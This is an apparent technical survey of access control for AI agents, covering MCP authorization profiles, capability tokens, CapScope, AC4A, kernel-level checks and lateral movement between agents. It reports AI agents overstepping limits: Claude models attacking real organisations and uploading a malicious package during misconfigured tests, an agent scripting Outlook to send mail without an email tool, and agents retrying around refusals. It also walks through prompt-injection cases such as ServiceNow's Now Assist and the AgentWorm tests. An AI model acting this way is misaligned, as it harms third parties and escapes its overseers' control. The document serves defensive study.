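The OpenID Foundation, a standards body best known for login protocols, publishes the AuthZEN Authorization API, a standard for the access decisions that scopes leave open. It became final in January 2026, according to Olivier, who co-chairs the working group. The API defines how an enforcement point describes a request to a decision point, using a subject, an action, a resource and a context. A company can therefore buy its gateway and its policy engine from different suppliers.

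An MCP tool call does not arrive in those four parts, so somebody has to define the translation. Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), in *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization*, proposed in February that each tool's definition include its own mapping. The OpenID Foundation (2026) announced in June that the working group had approved the profile as an official draft. At the end of July, Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), in *Getting Cozy with COAZ*, announced new drafts with a simpler syntax and a default mapping for every MCP method. In that syntax, the mapping for the refund tool might look like this:

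```json
"evaluation": {
  "subject":  { "type": "identity", "id": "$token.sub" },
  "action":   { "name": "$tool.name" },
  "resource": { "type": "invoice", "id": "$params.invoice_id" },
  "context":  { "agent": "$token.?client_id",
                "amount_cents": "$params.amount_cents" }
}
```

Values that begin with `$token` come from the access token, and those that begin with `$params` come from the call's arguments. For Maya's request, the gateway would send the decision point this:

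```json
{
  "subject":  { "type": "identity", "id": "maya@shop.example" },
  "action":   { "name": "issue_refund" },
  "resource": { "type": "invoice", "id": "inv-2041" },
  "context":  { "agent": "billing-agent", "amount_cents": 120000 }
}
```

A policy can now depend on the person, the agent, the invoice and the amount. This example assumes that the token names both Maya and the agent, an assumption Olivier considers unreliable once a request passes through several agents.

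A mapping can also compute values. In the February draft, a sample money-transfer tool marks any transfer above 10,000 as highly sensitive. Another tool copies a file, which requires one permission check for reading the source and another for writing to the destination. The call proceeds only if both checks pass.

Under the February draft, the enforcement point must not run the tool if the decision is no, if it cannot evaluate the mapping, or if it cannot reach the decision point. An outage would therefore stop legitimate refunds too. Blocking calls during an outage is the right choice for payments but may be a nuisance for a tool that only reads the weather.

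The weak point is that the server offering the tool supplies the mapping. If the payment server's mapping leaves out the amount, the decision point cannot check it against the limit. Mappings are easy to get wrong, and even the draft's first example omits the required context field. Software that does not support the profile ignores the mapping, so the shop could publish careful mappings that no component evaluates. Tulshibagwale and Olivier advise confirming that at least one enforcement point on the path uses the mappings.

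In *Updated COAZ proposal*, a March message to the working group, Auto De Medeiros (2026) noted that the profile deliberately did not set standard names for actions and resource types. One server might then call a resource an invoice while another calls the same resource a payment, and the policy writer would have to learn both names.

### Rules about roles and attributes

The decision point still needs a policy. A role-based rule gives permissions to a role and assigns agents to it. An attribute-based rule also tests facts about the caller, the resource or the circumstances. The shop's refund rule would combine the two:

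```
allow issue_refund if
    the caller's role is billing
    and amount_cents is at most 50000
    and the invoice belongs to the customer on the ticket
```

*ToolGuardian* (2026) compared three ways of evaluating rules for tool calls: a logic program, hand-written heuristics, and a language model with the full policy in its prompt. Each decided all 20 test cases correctly. The developers wrote the cases alongside the rules, so the result shows that the software implemented the rules as intended but reveals little about how it would perform in a live system. The result also suggests that a language model adds nothing when the rules and facts are this clear. The model needed about 2,750 input tokens per decision.

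Some facts are hard to establish without a model, such as whether an account number came from the user or from a document the agent read. *ActGov* (2026) uses an isolated model to label such facts and fixed rules to make the decision. The rules first limit the agent to the minimum tools its task requires, then check each call against security policies. This division of work is sensible, but applying a correct rule to a wrong label still produces a wrong decision. An organization that relies on attributes therefore has to trust the source of every fact as well as whoever wrote the rules.

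### Signed tokens for one operation

With rules, the agent's authority is in a policy that the gateway looks up. A capability token puts the authority in the credential. Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, published in April, define such a token as a tuple:

```
c = (t, params, scope, ttl, σ)

t        the tool
params   the permitted parameters
scope    read, write or execute
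ttl      how long the token remains valid
σ        a signature that ties the token to its issuer
```

Before each call, the enforcement layer checks that the agent holds a valid token for the tool, that the arguments fall within `params`, that the operation is within `scope`, and that the token has not expired. The shop could give billing a ten-minute token to write refunds of up to $500 (50,000 cents) on invoice 2041, and the $1,200 call would fail the check on arguments. This assumes that `params` can limit values as well as which fields the agent may fill in. Acharya and Gupta define `params` only as a subset of the tool's schema, which could mean limits on fields alone or on values too.

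The tuple also lacks two fields that a refund token would need, the holder and a limit on uses. The gateway would therefore need some other way to detect that another agent had copied the token, and billing could present the same token for several $500 refunds within the ten minutes. The tokens in SAGA, described earlier, include both a holder and a quota of requests.

Acharya and Gupta have not implemented the design, so their figure of less than one millisecond per check is an estimate. They calculated its coverage by matching its features to a list of 23 kinds of attack, without testing it against them. By that count, the token layer alone is meant to address 17% of the list, and all four layers of the architecture together are meant to address 91%.

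Anyone using such tokens has to trust the issuer's signing key and issuing decisions. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), a policy engine tests seven conditions before it issues a token, and a gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call.

### CapScope: permissions outside the model

Coding agents usually run with their user's privileges, so an agent that can name a file can often change it. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) introduces CapScope, which replaces this default with explicit permissions. The agent's software keeps these permissions in a table that the model cannot read or edit.

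Before the agent reads any of the project's contents, a separate model call uses the user's request and the project's file names to predict which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code validates the prediction and sets it as the limit on permissions for the session. Each agent then receives its own permissions within that limit, and the software checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it.

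CapScope checks the arguments of each call. For a file, it resolves any links or relative paths to find the real location, then compares that location with the permitted folder. For a compound command, it checks each part separately, so permission to run tests does not extend to any command that follows on the same line.

Separate permissions help because the agent that reads hostile text often doesn't need to take the action the text requests. In the experiment, an orchestrator passed work to a runner that ran tests, a patcher that edited the code and a verifier that ran the tests again. A single policy for all four agents must permit code edits, because the repair requires them. CapScope can give that permission to the patcher alone. If planted text in the test output leads the runner to attempt an edit, CapScope blocks it.

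Bouras and colleagues tested five small Python repair tasks with instructions planted in five locations, such as a README file, a source comment or the test output. They ran each combination of task and location three times with Qwen3.5-flash, for 75 runs under each set of permissions.

| Permissions | Planted action carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's full privileges | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
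| One fixed policy that denies familiar hazards | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed policy barely helped because it did not forbid the planted actions, which were ordinary project operations. A policy written for the task helped more, and CapScope blocked most of what remained. The model was still easy to mislead and proposed the planted action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs.

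All three successful attacks came through a project file of agent instructions that the software loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues trace them to grants that were wider than a subtask needed, and to planted text that influenced which permissions an agent received. In both cases, the action was within the task's ceiling, so the check allowed it, as designed.

CapScope more than doubled the mean time. Five runs reached the 15-minute limit, which raised the mean well above the median of 208 seconds. The model repeatedly retried calls in 27 of the 34 runs with a planted proposal, which probably explains some of the delay, although the experiment did not isolate the effect of retries. Two of the seven repair failures occurred because the predicted ceiling left out a permission the patcher needed.

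The design relies on the code that builds the ceiling, stores the permissions, compares the arguments and intercepts every call. It does not control what a permitted command does once it starts, so the agent still needs a sandbox. A test command, for example, runs the project's own code. The results cover only one model and small tasks. CapScope's general definition pairs a type of action with a yes-or-no test on the arguments. Such a test could enforce a refund limit, but the implemented tests cover only files and commands.

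### AC4A: permissions on resources

An agent may be able to reach the same invoice through `read_invoice`, a search tool and a web page. If permissions are attached to tools, an administrator has to restrict each of these routes separately. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the resource instead. An application arranges its resources in a tree, and each permission combines a place in the tree with an action. For example, permission to read `Year(2026)::Month(June)` covers every calendar event in June 2026 and none in July.

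The application supplies two functions. One takes a call with its arguments and returns the permissions the call needs. The other compares a need with a grant and returns whatever is still missing. AC4A starts with the full need and subtracts each grant in turn. Suppose an agent requests events from 1 January to 15 February but may read only January:

```
needed     read, 1 January to 15 February
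granted    read, January
remaining  read, 1 to 15 February   (refuse)
```

AC4A allows a call only if the granted permissions cover everything the call needs. It checks each action separately, so permission to read never counts as permission to write.

The comparison function may safely overstate what is missing, which blocks some legitimate calls, but it must never understate it. Sharma and Grossman word this condition differently, calling the check sound as long as the function returns nothing outside the original need. A function that always returned an empty result would meet their condition and allow every call, so developers should follow the stricter version.

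AC4A applies the same permissions to agents that use a browser by covering the parts of a page the agent may not see or use. Parts not included in any mapping stay visible. This keeps headings and menus usable but also exposes any sensitive element that the mapping's author forgot.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a simple game and a flight booking, without measuring error rates. In the booking, an agent with permission to read June's calendar could not read July's or add an event. It could book a flight only after the user granted permission for that flight, and it still could not read the credit card.

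The $500 refund limit is hard to express in this design. Sharma and Grossman give the example of a $200 checkout limit, which would require separate resources for "checkout" and "checkout under $200". They plan to add conditions on values, but until they do, the shop would also need an attribute-based rule.

AC4A also relies on the application to describe its own calls correctly. If the application reports that a call needs access only to January when it also reads into February, AC4A enforces the wrong requirement. This could happen with the paper's sample calendar function, which infers the action from words in the operation's name and defaults to "read" if none match. An operation named `delete_event` would then need only read permission.

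### Four families of mechanism

In their November survey, Zhou and Zhang sort research on agent access control into four categories. Each handles a different part of access control and fails in a different way.

| Family | What it does | What it depends on | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy specification and derivation | Turns goals and preferences into rules that software can check | Rules that match what people meant | Sets the $500 limit |
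| Identity and delegation | Establishes who acts for whom, and with what authority | Reliable identities, and services that interpret grants correctly | Shows that billing acts for Maya |
| Action and resource enforcement | Checks operations where tools run or software reaches resources | Seeing every relevant operation and knowing its effects | Compares $1,200 with the limit |
| Information-flow control | Limits where data may go and what it may influence | Accurate records of where data came from | Keeps the invoice from going to an outside service |

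The survey places AC4A among the enforcement mechanisms. CapScope belongs there too, although its preflight step also derives a policy. The designs above do little to control information once an agent has read it. CaMeL, one of the information-flow systems in the survey, separates planning from data processing and tracks which values depend on which sources, so a policy can take those sources into account at each tool call.

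The families have to work together, and a limit set in one can be missing from another. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the credential grants only a general permission to send mail. The mail service accepts the credential and has no basis for rejecting a message to Bob. The shop would have the same problem if its policy contained the $500 limit but the payment server received only the scope `refunds:write`.

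They express the requirement as a formula:

```
α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧
```

Here `P` is the approved policy, `M(P)` is the set of credentials and checks that implement it, and `E` gives every effect those controls allow. The function `α` translates these effects into the policy's terms, and `⟦P⟧` is the set of effects the policy permits. In the shop, the controls would allow a $1,200 refund that the policy forbids, so the condition fails even though every component works correctly. Software can check the condition only if the policy uses a suitably restricted language, the tool descriptions include every effect, and no route bypasses the controls.

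### The burden of policies and approvals

Few organisations are likely to write and maintain all these rules. Sharma and Grossman consider writing and updating mappings the most significant practical limitation of AC4A. They wrote one for Outlook's calendar without Microsoft's help, but a change to the web page could break it. A critic might also object that people who have to approve every exception will soon approve them without reading.

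Models can help draft permissions. AC4A can turn a sentence, such as a request to grant access to July's calendar, into a formal permission, which the user reviews before it takes effect. CapScope drafts its permissions without any review, and in the experiment, omitted permissions caused two of 75 repairs to fail. That failure rate seems low, although larger tasks would probably lead to more omissions.

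AC4A offers four ways to handle a refusal. In "Ask" mode, the agent requests permission from the user. In "Skip" mode, it suggests a way around the forbidden resource or asks how to proceed. In "Infer" mode, a model proposes the missing permission and the user confirms it. In "YOLO" mode, the system grants the permission without involving the user and the agent retries until it succeeds, which defeats the check. Sharma and Grossman acknowledge that this mode provides no security beyond a log.

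There is less evidence about approvals. Bouras and colleagues disabled them in their experiment and did not study how people respond to requests. They suggest that a user could end the retries by rejecting the first planted action. Repeated calls could also wear a user down, and approving just one would let the attack through.

Zhou and Zhang propose asking for approval less often by letting one approval cover several calls that carry out the same decision, as long as the approval's conditions hold. The request should include what extra access it would allow and whether there is a less intrusive way to do the task. An agent could also start with permission only to explore, and request more once it knows what its plan requires.

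The AuthZEN working group is drafting a companion profile for authorization decisions that can't be made immediately. In the OpenID Foundation's example, an agent attempts a payment above a threshold and receives a reference to a pending request, so it can resume later. After a manager approves, the decision point evaluates the policy again, and the payment goes ahead only if the other rules still permit it.

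The shop could use the same arrangement for refunds. Billing would refund up to $500 on the customer's own invoice without approval, and a manager would decide on larger refunds. If most disputes are over small amounts, the manager would receive few requests and have time to read them.

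## Complete mediation: checking every route to an effect

The shop's gateway can correctly allow or deny every call to `issue_refund` and still not control every refund. The payment company probably has a website where staff can issue refunds. If the billing agent can operate a browser in which Maya is signed in to that site, it can refund the $1,200 there, and the gateway never receives a call to check. Complete mediation would require checking the refund itself, however it is requested.

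### An agent with no email tool

Something similar happened when an employee wanted an agent to send email. The company had not given the agent an email tool, so the agent wrote a PowerShell script and sent the message through Outlook using the employee's own access. Michael Forrester of Accenture told the story at a developer summit in Toronto, and Ben Greenberg reported it in November in *Your Agent Has a Side Door* (2026).

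Forrester did not count this as a security violation, because the agent used only what was already on an approved machine. That seems fair if nobody had forbidden the agent to send mail. A missing tool doesn't show whether the administrator meant to ban the action or just never connected the tool. An administrator who wants a ban has to define it by the effect, here sending mail, and then look for every way to produce that effect.

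Greenberg lists four routes and recommends writing down whose identity the mail service receives on each.

| Route | How the agent sends the mail | Identity the mail service receives |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Calls an MCP email tool through the gateway | Possibly a narrow identity for the application |
| Shell (a program that runs typed commands) | Runs a script that operates the local mail program | The employee |
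| Signed-in browser | Uses the employee's open webmail session | The employee |
| Stored credential | Presents a token it finds in its environment | Depends on the token |

The gateway covers only the first row. (An agent might also ask another agent to send the mail, which the next section covers.)

Administrators often try to close the shell route with a command denylist, but this works badly because a shell usually offers several ways to do the same thing. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* cites a test of 1,709 denylists from GitHub, in which 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

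### What the receiving service can decide

All four routes end at the mail service, so a check there also covers routes nobody thought to list. Greenberg therefore recommends making the mail service refuse the message. But on the shell and browser routes, the service receives the employee's identity and probably can't distinguish the agent's message from one the employee wrote. If the employee may write to anyone, the service will accept the agent's mail too.

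One remedy is to run the agent under its own account, on a machine where the employee is not signed in. The mail service can then apply a separate rule to the agent. This makes the agent less convenient, because it cannot use the employee's calendar and files until somebody grants it access.

The other remedy is a rule that applies to everyone. The payment company could hold any refund above $500 until a manager approves it, whether the request comes from the gateway, the website or a script. This works even if the company cannot tell agents from people, though it also slows down staff. The approval must require a credential that the agent cannot access, or the agent could approve its own refund.

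A receiving service can't check everything. The payment company doesn't know which customer opened the ticket, so the shop still has to check that the invoice belongs to that customer. Some effects, such as deleting a file on the agent's own machine, involve no outside service and can only be prevented on that machine.

### Containers for tool servers

Many MCP servers run on the user's machine with all of the user's privileges. A server that looks up addresses on a map could therefore read the user's private keys. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) propose that each server come with a manifest, a file declaring the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or making outgoing connections. When the server starts, the user narrows each kind to a particular folder or web address. AgentBound then runs the unmodified server in a container, an isolated environment with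 its own files and network rules, and blocks any access the user has not granted.

Bühler and colleagues had language models draft the manifests from the source code of 296 popular servers. They sent 96 drafts to the servers' developers, and about three quarters never replied. Their main accuracy figure, 80.9%, comes from the 21 developers who gave a verdict, 17 of whom accepted the draft.

Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The drafts matched theirs exactly for 28 servers and differed by one permission for another 14. Bühler and colleagues report 96.5% agreement, but that figure is inflated because it counts every permission that both versions left out. Most of the errors were omissions, which would stop a server from doing legitimate work but would not give it excess access.

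The researchers then ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound contained the attacks from eight servers and some forms of the attack from a ninth, but did not stop the other five. It blocked a map server that secretly changed the address it contacted, because the container allowed connections only to the real address. It could not stop a time-zone server whose description included an instruction for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with another server's tool, because the transfer used a connection the user had allowed.

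The container added between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds when a server started, and less than a millisecond to each later operation. That delay is small enough to make the container worth using for any server whose code the operator hasn't read. It would not have stopped the Outlook script, because that route did not go through an MCP server. It also could not enforce the refund limit, because the shop's payment server has to contact the payment company to issue any refund, and the container has no rule about amounts.

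### Checks in the operating system

A program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places policy checks in the Linux kernel, where they apply to an agent and to every program it starts.

ActPlane's rules can depend on what happened earlier. For example, it can label any process that reads a file of passwords, pass the label on to whatever that process writes or starts, and stop any process with the label from connecting to the outside. Depending on the rule, ActPlane blocks the operation, kills the process, or only notifies the agent. An agent can add rules for itself while it works, but it cannot loosen the rules an operator loaded before the agent started.

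Zheng and colleagues tested 38 rules from real coding projects, such as running the tests before committing a change. For each rule, they prepared two recorded sequences of actions that followed it and three that broke it: one directly through a tool call, one through a script, and one hidden in a file that looked harmless.

ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while three systems that examine tool calls detected between 34% and 40%. All four detected direct violations about equally well, but the tool-level systems caught almost none of the hidden ones, because the call included only the harmless-looking file.

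ActPlane's errors came largely from the rules, which a language model had translated from ordinary prose. Given the missed cases, the model revised its rules once, and detection rose to 94.7%. Zheng and colleagues measured this on the same cases, so detection would probably be lower on new ones. ActPlane also wrongly interfered in 18 of the 76 compliant sequences, or nearly a quarter. The three tool-level systems did so in 24 to 28, but ActPlane's rate of interrupting borderline legitimate work is still high enough to frustrate users.

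When ActPlane's refusal included an explanation of which rule the agent had broken, the agent went on to comply in 97.7% of detected violations, compared with 31.4% when the refusal gave only a generic error.

A second test used 361 office tasks that asked an agent to do something harmful, such as leaking credentials or altering financial records. Without ActPlane, the agent caused harm in 106 tasks, and ActPlane stopped 78 of those. In some of the 28 it missed, the harm was in the wording of a message or the contents of a file, which ActPlane does not inspect. In others, the rules were correct, but the agent changed something inside a service, such as by editing a database, through a path that ActPlane did not monitor.

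Refunds belong in that last group. At the kernel level, a refund is an encrypted connection to the payment company, much like an invoice lookup.

The 74% success rate may also be generous because a model wrote each task's rules from the task description, which in this benchmark contains the harmful request. Text planted in a customer's ticket would reach the agent after the rules were in place, so whoever wrote them would not have seen it. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without it.

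ActPlane slowed execution only slightly, adding 1.9% to the time of a replayed agent session and at most 8.4% to a much heavier job, compiling the Linux kernel.

### Measuring which actions a control checks

AgentBound and ActPlane are hard to compare because each comes with tests that its own designers chose. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research* found that researchers almost never evaluate isolation and access-control systems against each other on a shared benchmark. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) take a step towards such a benchmark by testing different controls on the same actions.

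The guardscope paper lists 15 paths by which a model's decision can take effect, and eight arrangements of controls, from none to enforcement in the kernel. Guardscope first analyses a control's source code to predict which paths it can check. It then replays 15 fixed actions through a real agent host, without a model, so that every run is the same. A separate sensor in the kernel records what happened, and guardscope compares that record with the control's own log.

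Each action gets one of three results. It is "checked" if the control made a decision about it, "prevented" if something outside the policy, such as a firewall, blocked it, and "bypassed" if it took effect without a decision from the control. Before the count begins, guardscope attempts an action that the policy must refuse, and it starts counting only if the control refuses that action. Otherwise, a control that was still starting up would appear to have gaps.

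Seven of the actions were tool calls. The other eight wrote files, started programs, opened network connections or read credentials without a tool call.

| Control | Tool calls checked (of 7) | Other actions checked (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway alone | Only those sent over HTTP | 0 |
| The host's own permission checks plus a gateway | 7 | 0 |
| ActPlane in the kernel | 0 | 7 |

The last two rows are almost exact complements. On these counts, an operator who ran both would leave only one action unchecked, a type of network message that ActPlane is known not to cover. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining layers but did not run this combination.

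A kernel control can in theory observe tool calls, since they also pass through the kernel. ActPlane's result of zero is a warning that a product may not do so. Coverage depends on which operations the developers chose to monitor, so a buyer should ask for a measurement.

According to the paper's analysis, five paths escape every control outside the kernel. They include a job the agent leaves with the system's scheduler and a background process that keeps running after the tool call ends. A second gateway would not help with either. However, this part of the finding rests mostly on reasoning rather than testing, because the 15 actions exercise only four of the 15 paths, including only one of these five. Guardscope also measures only coverage, so a gateway that approved every refund would score as well as one that enforced the limit.

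### A boundary that existed only in the prompt

An operator can also be wrong about whether a boundary exists. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. An assessment Anthropic published in September added a fourth incident. The models' prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

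In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target.

Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. It also faults the models for pursuing the task recklessly and tending to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Training has evidently helped, but a working firewall would have kept all of these models off the internet.

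Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

When the work requires a connection, cutting it is not an option. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Such a test needs limits on which systems the model can contact.

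The misconfiguration should have been easy to find before the exercise began, by trying to open an outside website from inside the test environment. Anthropic instead had to search transcripts afterwards. Its first search, of about 141,000, missed the fourth incident, and a later one covered about 481 million. Searching transcripts can reveal an open connection only if a model tried to use it.

### Testing for effects that remain possible

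A test of an agent's restrictions should therefore produce two results: what the agent did, and which unauthorized effects were still possible when it finished. Suppose the shop runs its billing agent on 200 ordinary tickets, and a tester then deliberately attempts a $1,200 refund by each route, from the agent's own machine and with the credentials available there. The invented results might look like this:

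| Route to a $1,200 refund | Times the agent tried it | Did the tester's attempt succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| `issue_refund` through the gateway | 3 | No, the gateway refused |
| A script with a stored payment key | 0 | Yes |
| Maya's signed-in browser | 0 | Yes |

An administrator who looked only at the middle column would worry about the tool, which is the only route the shop has closed. The zeros come from one model on 200 tickets. They could change with a new model, or if the gateway refuses a request and the agent looks for another way. This could happen even without an attacker. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research* cites a study in which agents took harmless but out-of-scope actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompts.

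The tester has to check for the refund at the payment company, ideally in a trial account, because the gateway's log contains nothing about the script or the browser. The tester must also repeat the test whenever somebody installs a program on the agent's machine, signs in to a website there or stores a new key.

Testers cannot be sure they have listed every route. Toyoda and colleagues compiled their 15 paths from existing agent hosts, and new software may add others. This is another reason to have the payment company enforce the limit. If it does so on every request, the tester can send requests directly to the company using each credential the agent can reach, and it matters much less which program the agent would have used.

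## Lateral movement: how one compromised agent reaches others

A customer who misleads the support agent may get an undeserved $400 refund even if the shop closes every side route on the billing agent's machine and the payment company enforces the refund limit. The support agent can ask the billing agent for the refund, and the billing agent's call breaks no rule.

### From stolen passwords to ordinary messages

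In ordinary network security, lateral movement is when an attacker who has broken into one computer, often not the one they want, uses hijacked or upgraded credentials to move to others. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes the defender's task as a graph problem, because a security team can't sensibly choose which machine to quarantine without knowing how logins connect it to the rest. One standard research dataset covers 12,425 users and 17,684 machines, too many to trace by hand.

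Lateral movement is the spread of an attacker's influence from one compromised agent to others. Planted text that misleads an agent is enough to compromise it, even if nobody has altered its code or stolen its credentials. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) write that this influence usually spreads through messaging channels, shared data stores and the broad permissions that people give to agents. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes the case that matters most for access control, in which an agent with few privileges influences one with more because the second agent treats the first one's output as part of its working context.

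The attacker needs no access to the channel between the two agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the compromised agent relays the text through its normal interface. In the shop, the customer only writes a ticket. The real support agent then sends a permitted message, and the message broker delivers it.

Two simpler failures look similar to lateral movement. In the first, an agent misuses its own tools, as when a ticket leads the support agent to promise a refund with `reply_to_customer`. The second is a confused deputy with no other agent involved, in which an agent uses its legitimate access on behalf of someone who lacks that access. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher persuaded an agent they did not own to hand over a file listing 124 emails from a mailbox it could access, most of them unrelated to the researcher.

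Lateral movement requires an attacker's influence to pass from one agent to another, which a confused deputy attack does not, although the second agent is often a confused deputy too. This difference affects the remedy, because removing a tool from a support agent stops that agent from misusing it but doesn't change what a billing agent will do at the support agent's request.

### Classes by the boundary crossed

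Brodt and colleagues classify lateral movement by the boundary it crosses. The first two classes below stay on one device, and the other two cross between devices.

| Boundary | How the influence crosses it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Between agents in one application | One agent's output misleads the coordinating component, which runs another agent | Prompt Infection, a 2024 demonstration |
| Between applications on one device | A misled agent uses its operating-system permissions to start other applications | A calendar invitation that misled Google Assistant |
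| Between users' copies of one application | An assistant copies the planted instructions into what it sends out | Morris II, a 2024 demonstration with email assistants |
| Between different applications | One application stores poisoned data that another reads later | A support-tracker ticket that misled the coding assistant Cursor |

Their table of 36 incidents and studies marks lateral movement in 11, but labels only one of those "cross-agent". Four others are labeled as abuse of permissions, including one in which a coding agent exposed a service on its machine. That case looks more like an agent misusing its own access. The public record therefore contains fewer attacks that pass from agent to agent than the total of 11 suggests.

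A person can also unknowingly carry the influence from one agent to another. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies assistants that have no channel to each other. One user's assistant writes adversarial text into a document, the user sends the document to a colleague, and the colleague's assistant reads it. The paper calls this "artifact-mediated propagation". Rules about which agents may exchange messages would not apply, because the agents never exchange any.

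Planted text can spread from agent to agent over several hops. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises tests of AgentWorm, an experimental worm that researchers ran on an isolated copy of OpenClaw. Across 2,250 trials with five models, the full attack succeeded 63% of the time. In tests capped at five hops, the worm averaged more than four when it spread through web links or add-on skills, and three when it spread only through conversation, where the wording degraded as agents passed it on.

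In those tests, a call-time filter on command execution could block the harmful command, but the instructions still persisted and spread. The paper calls such an agent an "asymptomatic carrier", which might do harm later if somebody widened its permissions. An administrator who saw only the refused command could easily conclude that the attack was over.

### Counting the tools within reach

The shop's administrator can estimate the possible damage by counting tools. For an agent `a` and a number of hops `k`:

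```
reach(a, k) = the tools of a, plus the tools of every agent
              that a can influence in k hops or fewer
```

Support can message billing, and billing can message admin, so the count from the support agent is as follows.

| Hops | Newly reached agent | Newly reached tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Support itself | `read_ticket`, `reply_to_customer` | 2 |
| 1 | Billing | `read_invoice`, `issue_refund` | 4 |
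| 2 | Admin | `delete_account` | 5 |

If the shop closes the channel from billing to admin, the total stays at four no matter how many hops the administrator allows. Closing the channel from support to billing would reduce the total to two, but then support could no longer get a disputed charge resolved.

These totals are upper bounds because they assume that each agent does what the previous one asks. An agent may refuse, as the admin agent usually did in Stettler and colleagues' tests, and a gateway can also block the final call.

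Suppose the billing agent forwards one in five planted closure requests, and the admin agent would act on one in five if it received them all. If the two agents' mistakes were independent, one attempt in 25 would succeed. But two agents built on the same model may well fail on the same requests, and the success rate could then be as high as one in five.

The bound also depends on a complete map of the channels. In the earlier example, support writes to a shared file of customer notes that admin reads, so text can get from support to admin in one hop. That brings the total back to five, even with the billing-to-admin channel closed. The map must also include replies, because a misled billing agent can put misleading text in its answer to a request from support, even though it cannot start an exchange with support.

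The count treats all tools alike, so an administrator should also look at which tools each hop adds. The count is probably most useful for comparing designs, especially before adding an agent. In a team where any agent can call any other, every agent is within one hop of every tool, and each new agent extends the reach of all the others.

### ServiceNow's default team

ServiceNow's Now Assist, a platform companies use to automate work such as running a help desk, had a team of this kind by default. In November 2025, The Hacker News reported tests of the platform by Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells security products for online business software.

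Now Assist agents can find and enlist one another without anybody placing them in a shared workflow. According to AppOmni, this depended on three settings, all on by default. The language model had to support agent discovery, and both available models did. The agents had to belong to the same team, and the platform automatically grouped agents deployed to the same chat assistant. Each agent also had to be marked as discoverable, and publishing an agent did this. When an agent could not complete a task, a component called the Orchestrator searched the team for another agent suited to it.

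Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One read and categorised help-desk tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. He also created an ordinary user who could file tickets but not read other people's.

As that user, he filed a ticket containing planted instructions. When the administrator later asked the first agent to deal with the ticket, the agent followed the instructions and enlisted the record-keeping agent, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the ordinary user's ticket, where that user could read them. In other tests, the agents gave a user the administrator role or sent record contents out by email. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout.

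ServiceNow's access rules correctly barred the ordinary user from the confidential ticket. By default, however, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of the person who starts the interaction, in this case the administrator. The permission check at the time of the call did not help because it used the administrator's privileges instead of the lesser privileges of the person who wrote the planted text. The case therefore combines lateral movement with a confused deputy.

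ServiceNow replied that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. Costello agreed on that point, telling The Hacker News that "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". Intent is a weak defence of the defaults, though, because AppOmni says users often do not realise that the platform has put their agents in one team. The two accounts mention no change to the defaults.

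AppOmni recommends separate teams, each with only the agents that one task needs. In this product, a team limits both which agents the Orchestrator can find and which agents can invoke each other, so splitting a team reduces the number of other agents each agent can invoke. AppOmni also advises requiring a person's approval before powerful tools run, and keeping the setting that overrides such approvals disabled, as it already was by default.

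AppOmni has a commercial interest in the finding. Costello built AgentGuard, AppOmni's product for monitoring agents, and the article promotes it. This is a reason to discount his remark that companies which have not examined their settings are "likely already at risk", especially since he describes only his own tests and no attack on a customer. The mechanism is not in dispute, and the main configuration fixes don't require AppOmni's product.

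### SEAgent: rules about the whole path

The check in the ServiceNow case covered the last call and the person who started the task, but not the text that led to the call. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu et al., 2026) proposes SEAgent, a defence that also examines the path to the call.

They begin with a broad definition of privilege escalation:

```
an action τ is privilege escalation if τ ∉ T(q)

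q      the user's request
T(q)   the smallest set of actions that fulfils it
```

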